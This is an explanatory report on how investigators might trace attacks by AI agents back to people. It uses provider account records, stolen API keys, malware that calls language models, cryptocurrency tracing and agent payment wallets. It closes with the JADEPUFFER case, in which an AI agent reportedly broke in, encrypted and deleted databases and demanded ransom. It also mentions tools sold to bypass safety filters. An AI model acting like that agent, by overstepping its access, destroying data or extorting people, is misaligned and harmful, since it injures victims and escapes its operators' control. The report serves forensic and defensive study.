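These cases are a small selection. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. Some parts of the operations ran without anyone present. For example, one Chinese-speaking group had 13 agents that collected documents from websites on a schedule.

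Anthropic identified two members of that group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing at QiAnXin, another security company. Anthropic does not say how it learned this. Such details are more likely to come from a person's ordinary use of an account than from its use in an attack, much as Park Jin Hyok's name came from his paid programming work.

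### False accounts and other people's prompts

A provider can sometimes identify customers who signed up under false names. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek's seemingly separate accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic says it traced these accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request. Metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff.

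Anthropic has not published the metadata, and it competes with all three companies, so the claim needs some caution. The method is plausible, though. It resembles the way Mandiant connected UglyGorilla's accounts, except that the provider can see all of its own accounts without needing a leaked user list.

When a reseller forwards requests, the account records may not identify the person who wrote them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. One was an engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company. The log would contain the engineer's instructions, but the engineer had never heard of the account. To find that person, investigators would need clues in the text or Moonshot's own customer records.

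Identity checks do not always prevent this. Anthropic can require customers to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country. But the same report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who set up imitation verification pages for other services. These pages relayed everything a victim entered to the genuine check, so the victim completed it with real documents, and the criminal kept the documents and the verified login. The account is then in the victim's name rather than the criminal's. The criminal also had bots that opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and passed identity verification automatically, so passing a check does not prove that a person was present.

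### API keys inside malware

Malware that calls a hosted model needs an API key, and anyone who obtains a copy of the program may be able to extract the key. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, looked for AI-dependent malware by searching for text patterns typical of AI providers' keys. It searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* reports that the search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys.

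Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* reports that most of the keys were leaked by accident, by developers who had left them in harmless software. To find the malicious files, the researchers looked for those with several keys, since malware may carry spares, as Cyber Security News notes. They also searched for prompts written into the programs and used a language model to judge which prompts were malicious.

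One result was MalTerminal, a program that asks GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The operator chooses between them from a menu, which shows that the developer expected a person to run the program. eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory* dates it to before November 2023 because MalTerminal used an OpenAI interface that the company has since retired. Nobody has found evidence that criminals used it, and The Hacker News (2025) says it may have been a demonstration or a tool for authorised testers.

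An outsider can learn little from the key itself beyond the name of the provider. OpenAI's keys, for example, contain a recognisable encoded marker. The provider can look up the account, how the customer paid and what else the key was used for. The network addresses in its logs can mislead, because if the malware calls the model from an infected computer, the address recorded will be the victim's. The earliest requests may be more useful, because developers usually test a program before releasing it and may do so from their own connection.

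When the provider revokes the key, the malware can no longer get new code or instructions from the model unless it has spare keys. SentinelLABS found 284 different keys in LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's cyber response team linked to the Russian military hacking group APT28. Revocation can also hinder investigators, since it may alert the attacker and ends the supply of new prompts, although the provider still has the old prompts until it deletes them.

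### Stolen access and the victim's bill

In May 2024, the security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking", from "large language model", for the theft of access to AI models. It estimated that one attack could cost the victim up to $46,000 a day. In early 2026, a developer who normally paid about $180 a month reported a bill of about $82,000 after somebody used a stolen key for Google's Gemini models for 48 hours.

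The account holder is the victim. The bill shows an investigator when the use began and which key or login was used, but not who made the requests.

Prompts sent with a stolen key can still lead to the thief. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used stolen keys throughout a month-long campaign of attacks on European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. Anthropic says the attacker rotated the keys through a local program so that the requests blended in with those of the legitimate owners. The company still linked 42 targets to this one person. In another case, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations and to develop an online shop for stolen card details. The shop belonged to an operator who used the alias frkoo, and work on a private project is strong evidence of who was using the key.

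The Russian-speaking criminal with the imitation verification pages left a similar opening. Whenever the attacker's system obtained a victim's keys, it automatically switched from the attacker's keys to the victim's. A provider that sees the same job stop on one account and continue on another can look at the first account, which the attacker had to obtain somehow.

The prompts may be missing if the victim rents the model through a cloud company. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, does not save prompts and replies unless the customer turns on logging. Sysdig found attackers checking that setting. A victim who never turned it on may have a large bill and the callers' network addresses, but no record of the prompts.

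Microsoft's Storm-2139 case shows how investigators can trace stolen keys to named people. The group stole keys from customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and sold access to others, along with software to bypass the safety filters. Buyers used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. They were using an image generator rather than an agent, but the billing problem was the same, because the customers in Microsoft's records were the ones whose keys had been stolen.

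In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia and got permission to seize a website the group relied on. The seizure gave Microsoft evidence about how the group's business worked. It also led members to speculate online about who the ten defendants were, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. In February 2025, the company named four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had identified two more in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

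Microsoft has not explained exactly how it matched each alias to a name, and its complaint is a civil allegation, not a conviction. The victims' accounts were only a starting point for investigators, because the thieves also needed a website and customers, and they talked to each other. An agent that steals keys for its own use needs no website, customers or accomplices, so the same approach would give investigators less evidence.

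No reliable total exists for stolen keys. GitGuardian, which looks for leaked passwords and keys, reported in 2026 that it had found about 1.3 million for AI services in code published on GitHub during 2025, 81% more than the year before. Many of those may never have been stolen. Pillar Security recorded about 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI servers over roughly 40 days from December 2025, although one attacker can be responsible for many sessions. In Anthropic's 2026 cases, frkoo alone downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search them for keys and passwords. Stolen access therefore seems easy to get, so an investigator who traces an agent to a paying customer should check for theft before assuming that the customer ran it.

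### Models with no provider

If the operator runs an open-weight model privately, no provider has the prompts. But as Chocron and colleagues point out, companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI also host these models, and their customers have accounts just as other providers' customers do.

PromptLock shows what evidence remains when no model provider runs the model. The security firm ESET found this ransomware in August 2025, and it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. It used an open-weight model from OpenAI, so there was no key for a provider to revoke. The program did not have to carry the model, a file of many gigabytes, because it could contact a separate server running it. A victim's network log might contain that server's address, and the hosting company would have its usual customer records. The prompts, if anyone saved them, would be on the server's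 disk.

The size of the model affects how many account and payment records exist. The largest open-weight models need several expensive graphics processors, which most people would have to rent. The rental company knows who pays, but that person isn't the operator if the operator hijacked the machine. The model PromptLock used can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. An operator who already has one at home doesn't need to rent one, and the record of its purchase looks like that of any other computer.

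## Cryptocurrency payments

An operator who runs a model at home may have no account with a model provider or hosting company. But anyone who demands a ransom has to give the victim somewhere to pay, usually a cryptocurrency address. Investigators can follow money from that address without a subpoena.

### What a blockchain records

A blockchain is a list of transactions with copies on many computers. On a public one, such as Bitcoin's, anyone can look up every payment. Each transaction shows the sending and receiving addresses, the amounts and the approximate time. An address is a string of letters and numbers, and whoever has its secret key can spend the money there.

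The list of transactions contains no names. Software can also create new addresses for free, so one person may have thousands, and investigators have to work out which ones belong together. They mainly use the common-input rule, under which they assume that if a single transaction spends money from several addresses, one owner controls them all. The transaction needs a signature from each address's key, and normally one person's wallet software holds all those keys. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) describes the rule as useful in practice although not true in general, and cites an experiment in which it identified more than 69% of the addresses in one type of wallet.

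The rule fails to link addresses that their owner never spends from together. It can also treat different people as one owner. In a CoinJoin, several people combine their payments in one transaction so that outsiders cannot easily match senders with recipients. If Anna has 50 addresses, Ben has 200 and they join one CoinJoin, the rule assigns all 250 addresses to one owner. *Full Bitcoin Blockchain Data Made Easy* (2021) warns that such mergers can dramatically affect the results.

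Analysts try to remove CoinJoins first, but this is difficult too. *Analysis of Input-Output Mappings in Coinjoin Transactions with Arbitrary Values* (2025) reports that the original filter in BlockSci, a research tool, missed many newer CoinJoins and flagged many ordinary transactions as CoinJoins.

Another rule is based on change. Somebody who pays 0.3 bitcoin from an address containing 1 bitcoin usually sends the other 0.7 to a new address of their own, so analysts guess which receiving address belongs to the payer. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) notes that it is hard to measure how often this guess is wrong because researchers lack data on the right answers. *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) used only the common-input rule because the alternatives tend to produce false positives.

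Police often buy this analysis from companies. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared the results of the market leader, Chainalysis, with the records of three illegal services that police had seized. Accuracy ranged from 24.54% to 94.85% depending on the service, with under 0.5% false positives. A Chainalysis label was therefore strong evidence that an address belonged to one of these services, but a missing label was only weak evidence that it didn't. A lone attacker with a few addresses could be harder to recognise than a marketplace with thousands of customers.

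American courts have accepted such evidence. In March 2024, a jury convicted Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' bitcoin to hide its origin. He received a 12.5-year sentence, according to L33tz and Baydakova. According to a court opinion quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, both Chainalysis and CipherTrace, the defence's expert, relied on the common-input rule. Keely (2026), in *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction on 25 September 2026 and found the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to the service sufficiently reliable. Groupings of addresses can still be wrong, and *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that errors could lead to false convictions.

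### From a ransom to a name in four transactions

In this invented example, an agent encrypts a company's files and leaves a note demanding that it send 1 bitcoin to address A. The company pays. The example leaves out transaction fees.

| Transaction | From | To | What investigators can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company: 1 bitcoin | A: 1 | This is the ransom, because A is in the note |
| 2 | A: 1 | B: 0.4; C: 0.6 | Whoever has A's key split the money, but B or C may belong to somebody else |
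| 3 | C: 0.6; E: 0.15 | D: 0.75 | C and E probably have the same owner |
| 4 | D: 0.75 | F: 0.75 | The money has reached an exchange, which uses F for one customer's deposits |

Transaction 3 is useful evidence because E had received 0.15 bitcoin a week earlier from another company that had paid a ransom. The same person may be behind both attacks.

After transaction 4, police need the exchange's database as well as the blockchain, because the exchange pools its customers' deposits and records each customer's balance in that database. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) argues that a link to an exchange is perhaps the most important thing tracing can find, because police can ask the exchange for its customer data. An exchange that checks identities has a copy of the customer's passport or similar document, and often the details of the bank account that received the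 proceeds.

The customer may not be the attacker. The common-input rule connects C with E, but nothing in the table shows that the same person owns D. The customer may have bought the bitcoin for cash from a stranger. In addition, 0.4 bitcoin of the ransom is still at B and may belong to a partner.

Tracing can also fail at the first step, because the address in the note may belong to nobody involved. In the JADEPUFFER extortion case, the address had been copied from documentation.

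### Why cash-out is so informative

Cash-out means turning cryptocurrency into ordinary money or goods that a person can use. It is usually the most informative point in the trail because it can show that a person benefited. An agent can use a server or more model calls, but if ransom money pays somebody's rent, that person has benefited, even if they had little or no part in the attack.

US investigators used a purchase of this kind after the theft of 119,754 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. They traced some of the money to a Walmart gift card used in an account in Heather Morgan's name. In February 2022, they arrested Morgan and her husband, Ilya Lichtenstein, and recovered about 94,000 of the bitcoin. Both pleaded guilty in 2023.

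Cashing out the cryptocurrency shows who benefited but doesn't establish that this person chose the target, since the attacker might have paid them in bitcoin for some work.

Criminals can also hide the beneficiary. Mixing services like Bitcoin Fog pool many people's money and pay it out to new addresses. Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain, processed more than $2 billion while it was under US sanctions between August 2022 and March 2025. Privacy coins such as Monero hide the sender, recipient and amount on the blockchain. Investigators may still see money enter a mixer or an exchange that sells Monero, but they can often only guess which later withdrawal matches it.

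Some exchanges do little to check who their customers are. The US Department of Justice says that 9% of the bitcoin sent to one exchange, Cryptex, came from addresses associated with services that cybercriminals often use. That bitcoin was worth $162 million. The US government seized Cryptex's domains, and Dutch police seized its servers. The servers might contain useful records, but an exchange that never checked its customers' identities has no identity documents to hand over.

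Attackers can also hire "drops", people who receive money and pass it on. An account in a drop's name can pass an identity check with genuine documents. In *From Dirty Crypto to Clean Money*, the security company Flare found at least 44 services on leading Russian-language forums that offered to obscure or cash out cryptocurrency. It concluded that most cybercriminals make modest profits that they can spend in cash or move through drops. If police find a drop, that person may be able to say who hired them, although an AI agent could in principle have done the hiring by message.

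Finally, unspent money is weak evidence that an agent has no owner. If a ransom has not moved for a year, the owner may be waiting for police to lose interest, may have lost the key or may not exist. Most of the Bitfinex money did not move for more than five years, although a person living in New York controlled it.

### How spending connected a Russian operation

Investigators can also trace money backwards, from a purchase to whoever paid for it. *Watch Your Back* (2022) found that searching in both directions reveals links between criminal campaigns that a forward search alone would miss. Backward tracing helps when an attacker wants information rather than money, because there is no ransom to follow.

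In July 2018, US prosecutors charged 12 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over hacking during the 2016 US election. The indictment says the officers laundered the equivalent of more than $95,000 and used mainly bitcoin to buy servers, domains and other services. They used hundreds of email accounts for these purchases, sometimes opening a new one for each. They also gave false customer details. They registered dcleaks.com, which published stolen emails, under the invented name "Carrie Feehan" of New York, and gave the address "usa Denver AZ" for another order.

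The payments linked purchases that the officers had made under different false names. According to the indictment, the officers mined some of their bitcoin, receiving new coins in return for computing work that helps run the network. Coins from this mining operation paid for dcleaks.com. Others went to an address belonging to "Daniel Farell", the invented customer who renewed a domain used by malware in the Democratic Party's network. Coins from that address also paid for servers and domains used to steal passwords.

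Money from another address paid for a private network connection that somebody then used to log in to the Twitter account of Guccifer 2.0, who claimed to be a lone hacker. The rest of the money at that address paid for a server in Malaysia that hosted dcleaks.com, so Guccifer 2.0 and the leak site were using the same funds.

One email account linked blockchain transactions to ordinary records. It received hundreds of payment requests, including one to send 0.026043 bitcoin to a particular address, and a matching transaction appeared on the blockchain shortly afterwards. Unlike the blockchain, an email account has login records that police can request.

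The payments linked the servers to the false names, but they did not identify any officer. Mined coins can be traced back only to the mining reward, because they had no previous owner. The officers' names must have come from other evidence, and no court has tested that evidence because the case has not gone to trial. An AI agent that paid for all its servers from one wallet would leave a similar pattern, so shared spending shows that purchases belong to one operation but not whether a person made them.

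### How agents pay with x402

Many agents now have wallets so that they can pay for data and computing without someone approving each purchase. One common method is x402, a payment standard named after the web status code 402, "payment required". Coinbase, an American crypto exchange, released it in May 2025. Most payments are in USDC, a stablecoin whose issuer promises to exchange each token for one US dollar.

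Based on the descriptions in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) and Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a weather forecast.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs a permission to move that amount from its wallet and sends it to the server.
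4. The server passes the permission to a facilitator, a company that checks it.
5. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.
6. The server delivers the forecast.

The blockchain then shows the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount, the time and the facilitator's address. It doesn't show what the agent bought or who controls the agent. The seller's server may have logged the request and the network address it came from, so an investigator would want that log as well.

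The payment does not prove that an agent was involved. Ling and colleagues found that an x402 payment leaves the same mark as any other USDC transfer made with a signed permission. They identified x402 payments by that mark together with a known facilitator's address.

A wallet usually needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, and the owner often sends it from another wallet, which leaves a clue to who the owner is. With x402, the facilitator pays the fee, so an agent's wallet may never need that transfer.

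### Where an agent's first money comes from

The agent still needs funds. Avalanche's *Autonomous AI Agent*, a tutorial from another blockchain project, shows the usual arrangement. The user creates an empty wallet for the agent, then signs a transfer to it from their main wallet. The default budget is $0.75. After that, the agent signs its own payments of $0.02 each, and the user can withdraw whatever is left to the main wallet.

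An investigator who finds the agent's wallet can therefore trace its first deposit to the main wallet and see where the main wallet's money came from. If it came from an exchange, the exchange probably has a customer's name. The withdrawal at the end also suggests that the person who supplied the money still controlled it.

Seed funding, the first money an agent receives, often points to a person. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a wallet lets an agent pay without approval, but operators can still shut down the model or the machines it depends on. However, the first deposit does not establish who controls the agent later. The sender may never have run the agent, or may have given it $50 and then abandoned it.

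Wallet companies hold other records. Base, a blockchain developed by Coinbase, lists several wallet services for developers. Coinbase's agent wallet has the user sign in with a code sent by email. Bankr asks for a separate account for the agent. Sponge lets a program register an agent and get a wallet with one request, and the example request includes a name for the agent but not for a person. An investigator would probably get an email address from Coinbase but might get only network addresses and payment history from Sponge.

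Seed funding is less informative when a company supplies wallets to many customers. The company may top them all up from a single treasury, so thousands of unrelated agents appear to have the same funder. Ling and colleagues warn that this looks the same on the blockchain as one operator funding a fleet of wallets. Only the company's own records can show which customer each wallet belongs to.

Their study shows how common such fleets are. On the Base blockchain, they counted 136.7 million x402 payments by 491,587 wallets in the 280 days to 23 June 2026, worth about $44 million. In 21% of these payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a completely closed group. Another 64% were between wallets that the researchers had grouped together, mainly because they shared a funder. One group had 337 wallets that each began with exactly $40 or $50, and 98% of the money its central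 wallet received went back to the funder.

In another case, three wallets made 27 million payments, almost all to themselves, and then stopped within two seconds of each other. Their first funds came from the exchanges Binance and Gate. The blockchain does not show who made those withdrawals, but the exchanges may have customer records for them. Inflating payment activity is different from hacking, but an investigator could use the same method to trace an agent used in an attack.

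### Can analysts tell an agent's wallet from a person's?

So far, transaction patterns don't reliably show whether a cryptocurrency address belongs to an AI agent or a person. Korolev's *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening* (2026) describes the largest attempt, a commercial system that scores 835 million addresses by their transaction patterns. One of its scores estimates whether an address belongs to an "autonomous economic agent".

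On Ethereum, Korolev tested that score on 10,007 addresses already labelled as agents:

| Share of all Ethereum addresses flagged | Share of the labelled agents found |
|---|---|
| 1% | 97.7% |
| 0.1% | 78.5% |
| 0.01% | 28.8% |

These figures overstate how well the system performs. The data contains about 323 million Ethereum addresses, so flagging 0.1% of them produces about 323,000, of which about 7,900 are labelled agents. The rest may be unlabelled agents or people wrongly flagged as agents, and Korolev says the share of errors is unknown. The test also used all the labelled addresses, including ones the system had already seen, so the system might do worse on new wallets.

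The label is also a problem, because a high score suggests automation rather than an AI agent. Korolev introduced the category partly because programs that compete for trading profits generate so much blockchain activity, and many of these programs are ordinary bots with no language model.

Ling and colleagues instead tested the timing of payments. People sleep, so a wallet whose payments follow a daily rhythm may have a person behind it. Among wallets with at least 50 payments, those of customers of publicly advertised services had much stronger rhythms than those in the closed groups. In a random pair with one wallet from each set, the customer's wallet would have the stronger rhythm 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 78% when customers' wallets were compared with those in the other linked groups.

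But that test compares two kinds of customer rather than comparing people with agents. An agent that works only when its owner asks for something would be active at the same hours as its owner, and a person can schedule payments through the night. Timing might support other evidence, but with an error rate this high, it can't identify anyone by itself.

Public registries of agents do not solve the problem either, partly because somebody who uses an agent for crime has little reason to register it. Ethereum's ERC-8004 standard lets owners register agents and their wallets, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) classified only 0.9% of registrations as genuine, active agents and nearly half as empty placeholders. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found that 746 sampled identities corresponded to only 605 wallets. It also found that the owner's address and the agent's wallet may differ,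 so an investigator has to check both.

### Freezing stablecoins

*Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) reports that agents mostly pay with stablecoins, particularly USDC. Investigators can ask the company that issues USDC to freeze it, which they can't do with bitcoin because no company controls it. Circle, which issues USDC, and Tether, which issues USDT, can each add an address to a blocklist. The address then cannot send that company's tokens, even with the key. Other tokens in the wallet are unaffected, and a quick attacker may have already swapped the stablecoins for something else.

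Anyone can see these freezes on the public blockchain. *StableAML* (2026) collected frozen addresses from it to train a system for detecting money laundering.

A stablecoin issuer can freeze an agent's wallet without knowing whose it is. Issuers check the identities of customers who buy tokens from them or redeem tokens for dollars, but these are mainly businesses and large traders. Most other people get their stablecoins from an exchange or another user, and then the issuer sees only the transfers that are public.

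Police may not need a court in the issuer's country to get a wallet frozen. In an investment fraud case, Israeli police asked Tether to freeze a wallet containing more than $10 million, which it did voluntarily. A district court cancelled the freeze order, but Israel's Supreme Court restored it and ruled that police may make such requests to foreign companies, according to Arutz Sheva's *העליון*.

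A freeze can also prompt a person to come forward. Anyone who wants the tokens back has to contact the issuer, and will probably have to explain who they are and where the money came from. If nobody contacts the issuer, investigators learn little, because a criminal whose ransom has been frozen has good reason to keep quiet.

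## The JADEPUFFER extortion case, trail by trail

In late June 2026, an AI agent broke into a company's database server, encrypted its configuration data and demanded bitcoin. The security company Sysdig recorded hundreds of the agent's commands but never saw the instructions that started it. To find out whether a person was behind the attack, investigators have to work back from the servers, a database password, an email address and a bitcoin address.

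*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), published on 1 July, described the attack as the first documented case of ransomware that a language model ran from start to finish. Michael Clark is Sysdig's director of threat research, and JADEPUFFER is the company's name for the operator. The agent used a known flaw to enter a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and from there attacked a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and then deleted whole databases.

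Clark emphasized the human role more when interviewed for CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. He still said the model's decisions drove the attack, but added that "a human still set up and pointed the operation", provided the servers and chose the victim. Accounts of the case often omitted the human role. For example, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's international incident database, *JADEPUFFER* (2026), says the agent encrypted or deleted records "without human intervention".

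| Subject | What Sysdig observed | What Clark inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The commands | More than 600, many with written explanations | A model was choosing them |
| The servers | Attacks from one address; another address in a code comment | A person set up both servers |
| The password | The agent used it, but Sysdig never saw the agent find it | Somebody had obtained it in an earlier break-in |
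| The victim | The agent attacked one particular database server | A person chose it |
| The second campaign | The same email address in a new ransom note | The same operator was responsible |

The evidence that a model wrote the commands is strong. They contained comments explaining each choice, which people rarely write in throwaway code. When one login failed, the agent sent a 15-line correction 31 seconds later that fixed the right fault. It also understood and acted on text planted for it to read.

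Sysdig has not published comparable evidence about a person, such as a prompt, a chat message or an operator's login. Clark may know more than he has published. He mentions planted text and a file saved "inside the jail", which suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy, although Sysdig does not say so. A decoy would explain why the company could record the agent's commands in such detail without seeing where they came from.

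### The servers

The attacks on the Langflow server came from a network address in the Netherlands. The agent also left a scheduled task that contacted the same address every 30 minutes, so the machine there also served as the command-and-control server. Because the attacks came from this machine, investigators know that the attacker could use it. The scheduled task alone would not establish that.

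There is much less evidence for the staging server, where the attacker supposedly collected stolen data. The agent's code included a comment that the data was "already backed up" to an address belonging to the hosting company InterServer. Sysdig found no evidence of this backup, and the model may have invented the backup, the address or both. Yet in the CyberScoop interview, Clark included the staging server in the infrastructure that a person had provided.

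*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), published on 20 July, described a second campaign against the same Langflow server. This time the command-and-control server was on Google Cloud. Sysdig's researchers downloaded the attacker's new ransomware from it, so this machine certainly existed.

An agent cannot rent the first machine it runs on, because it isn't running yet, so a person must have started it or started another program that did. But that person could have abandoned the agent before June, so a rented server doesn't show that anyone was still involved by then.

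The Google Cloud server is weaker evidence of a person, because the agent may already have been running and obtained the server itself. During the first campaign, the agent searched for login details for Google, Amazon and Microsoft cloud accounts. If it used a stolen account to create the new server, the account holder in Google's records would be another victim. An agent with money could also rent a server from a company that accepts cryptocurrency and does little to check customers' identities.

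The hosting companies' records are still a good place for police to start. Google normally asks new cloud customers for a payment method, even for a free trial. Login times could also show whether somebody kept returning to manage the servers, though an agent can log in as well.

The AI keys in this case would lead police to whoever owned the Langflow server, not to the account paying for the agent. CyberScoop reports that Sysdig found evidence of several models in the attack, and mentions keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. But Clark's first report lists those keys among the things the agent was searching for on the server.

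### The database password

The agent logged in to the database server as root, the account with full control. Clark's first report says the password's origin is unknown because Sysdig never saw the agent collect it from the victim's systems. CyberScoop wrote that this indicated a person had obtained it through an earlier break-in. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* also says a human found the initial credentials.

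That is plausible, but there are other explanations. The agent may have stolen the password in a session Sysdig didn't record. It may have guessed the password, since the server was open to the internet and the agent had tried default passwords elsewhere. Or somebody may have bought a list of passwords and given it to the agent without looking at the names on it.

The password does offer some evidence about who chose the victim. A root password for one server is of little use anywhere else, so if the agent started with it, somebody or something had probably selected that server before the attack.

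Investigators could check the database server's records for earlier logins. A successful login from an unfamiliar address a month before the attack might lead them to whoever first obtained the password. That person could be a criminal who sells access to others and knows nothing about JADEPUFFER.

### The email address

The ransom note gave a contact address at Proton Mail, a Swiss encrypted email service. The address was one letter followed by eight digits, and Sysdig could not find it in any earlier case. At first, Clark considered whether the model had made it up.

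The second campaign makes it less likely that the model invented the address. The new ransomware had the same address built in, and a model would be very unlikely to produce the same eight digits twice by invention. The address was probably stored somewhere, perhaps in the agent's instructions.

In a second report, Clark calls the shared email address the strongest link between the campaigns. However, Sysdig had published the address on 1 July, so a second attacker could have copied it. A copycat would have had little to gain, because victims would have written to somebody else, but might have used the address to mislead investigators.

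The network address in the Netherlands also appears in both campaigns and may be the better link. It was also public by then, but the second attacker had to control that machine or send traffic through it, not just copy the address into a program. Together, the two addresses make a single operator likely, unless the machine was a relay that many customers used. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026) reports that Sysdig had not answered the outlet's questions about how confident it was in the attribution.

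The shared address does not show that a person reads the mailbox. Proton cannot read its customers' stored messages, but Swiss authorities can order it to hand over details such as a recovery address and to record future logins. In 2021, Proton recorded a French climate activist's IP address after such an order. A login from a home connection would be stronger evidence of a person than a reply to a victim, because a model can negotiate by email.

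### The bitcoin address

The note gave a payment address beginning 3J98. Programmers may recognise it, because Bitcoin Wiki's *Invoice address* page uses it as the example of an address starting with 3. It also appears throughout other Bitcoin documentation, so it probably occurs many times in the text used to train language models.

Still, the address works. Clark found 737 confirmed transactions in its history and about 46 bitcoin received. The balance was zero because someone had immediately moved every deposit out. Tracing those deposits would lead to whoever moved them, as with any ransom address, but that person may not be the attacker.

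Clark gave two possible explanations. The model may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case the wallet belongs to a third party who collects stray deposits. Or the operator may have given the agent a real wallet whose address happens to match the example. Sysdig could not tell which was right without the agent's instructions.

An address of this type encodes a 160-bit number, so the chance that a new wallet would produce this particular one is about 1 in 10⁴⁸. The second explanation therefore requires that the operator already controlled the documentation address or had obtained its key. That is possible, but it is much more likely that the model copied a familiar example.

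Accidental payments to example addresses are a known problem, and *BIP21* (ethicnology, 2025) proposed preventing them by telling readers that the example addresses in one Bitcoin standard are deliberately invalid. The address in the JADEPUFFER note is valid, so a wallet will send money to it. Some of the 46 bitcoin may have come from people who copied an example without changing it, although the published totals do not show who paid or why.

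Insurance Journal's opinion piece *Viewpoint* (2026) offers a third explanation, that the attacker may have deliberately used a placeholder to rehearse the break-in without exposing a wallet or watching an inbox. It compares the case with NotPetya, a destructive 2017 attack that imitated ransomware. The piece wrongly describes the address as permanently empty, but that error does not affect its theory. The theory does assume that anyone skilled enough to carry out the break-in would not forget about payment. But an operator using an AI agent may have relied on the model's skill and forgotten about payment.

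The first campaign had another flaw as an extortion scheme. The agent generated a random encryption key, printed it once and never saved or sent it, so Clark concluded that paying would not have recovered the data. A copy might survive if something recorded the agent's output, but there is no evidence that the attacker planned to keep one.

These mistakes are evidence against a self-funding agent. Such an agent needs the ransom to pay for its computing, and it gains nothing when a victim pays a stranger. A human criminal also wants the money, but can live on other income after a mistake. This evidence is weaker if the agent runs on stolen model access, because its costs could then be close to zero, as Clark notes.

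### What the second campaign changed

The ransomware in the second campaign, ENCFORGE, was a finished program rather than a script the agent had improvised. It targeted about 180 file types, including AI models and training data. Sysdig saw the agent start it but has not published how many files it encrypted.

ENCFORGE handled its keys differently. It encrypted the files with a temporary key, then locked that key with a public key built into the program. Only someone with the matching private key can unlock it, so the attacker could sell a victim the means to recover the files. The new note contained no bitcoin address and told victims to email for payment instructions.

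This removes the main argument against a self-funding agent in the second campaign, because an agent with the private key, the mailbox and a wallet could have collected a ransom. Blockchain analysts also have no payment address to trace until a victim writes to the mailbox and receives one.

If police found the private key on somebody's laptop, they could check that it matched the public key in ENCFORGE. A match would connect the laptop to the ransomware far more firmly than an email address, which anyone could copy. It still wouldn't prove that the laptop's owner chose the victim, because a developer might supply the same program to several criminals.

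ENCFORGE also makes an unintended operation less plausible. An agent with an innocent task might go too far in a single session, but somebody or something had prepared this ransomware beforehand, along with a ransom note and a separate key-making tool. Clark says the change is consistent with an operator investing in reusable equipment. He also thinks a label in the agent's command, "gcp_h1", shows that the operator was tracking several targets. But the agent may have chosen the label itself, and Sysdig has not reported any other victims.

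### Combining the clues

The clues from the first campaign can be combined with the likelihood ratios introduced earlier. Every number in this calculation is an assumption, because nobody has measured how common such clues are.

Suppose that either a person launched the agent or the agent was ownerless, with prior odds of 50 to 1 in favour of a person. A ratio above 1 favours a person.

| Clue | Assumed probability if a person launched it | Assumed probability if it was ownerless | Assumed ratio |
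|---|---|---|---|
| Servers that appear to be rented | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| A password from outside the recorded session | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| A ransom address that the attacker cannot collect from | 3% | 1% | 3 |

The calculation is then:

50 × 1.5 × 3 × 3 = 675

The three clues multiply the odds that a person launched the agent by 13.5, bringing them to 675 to 1 and lowering the chance that it was ownerless from about 2% to about 0.15%. Much of that confidence comes from the starting odds. Someone who began with even odds would still see about a 7% chance that the agent was ownerless.

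Multiplying the ratios like this also assumes that the clues are independent, which they may not be. If an owner set up an agent and then abandoned it, the agent could have inherited both the servers and the password. Once investigators knew about the servers, the password would add little evidence. If its ratio were 1 instead of 3, the result would be 225 to 1.

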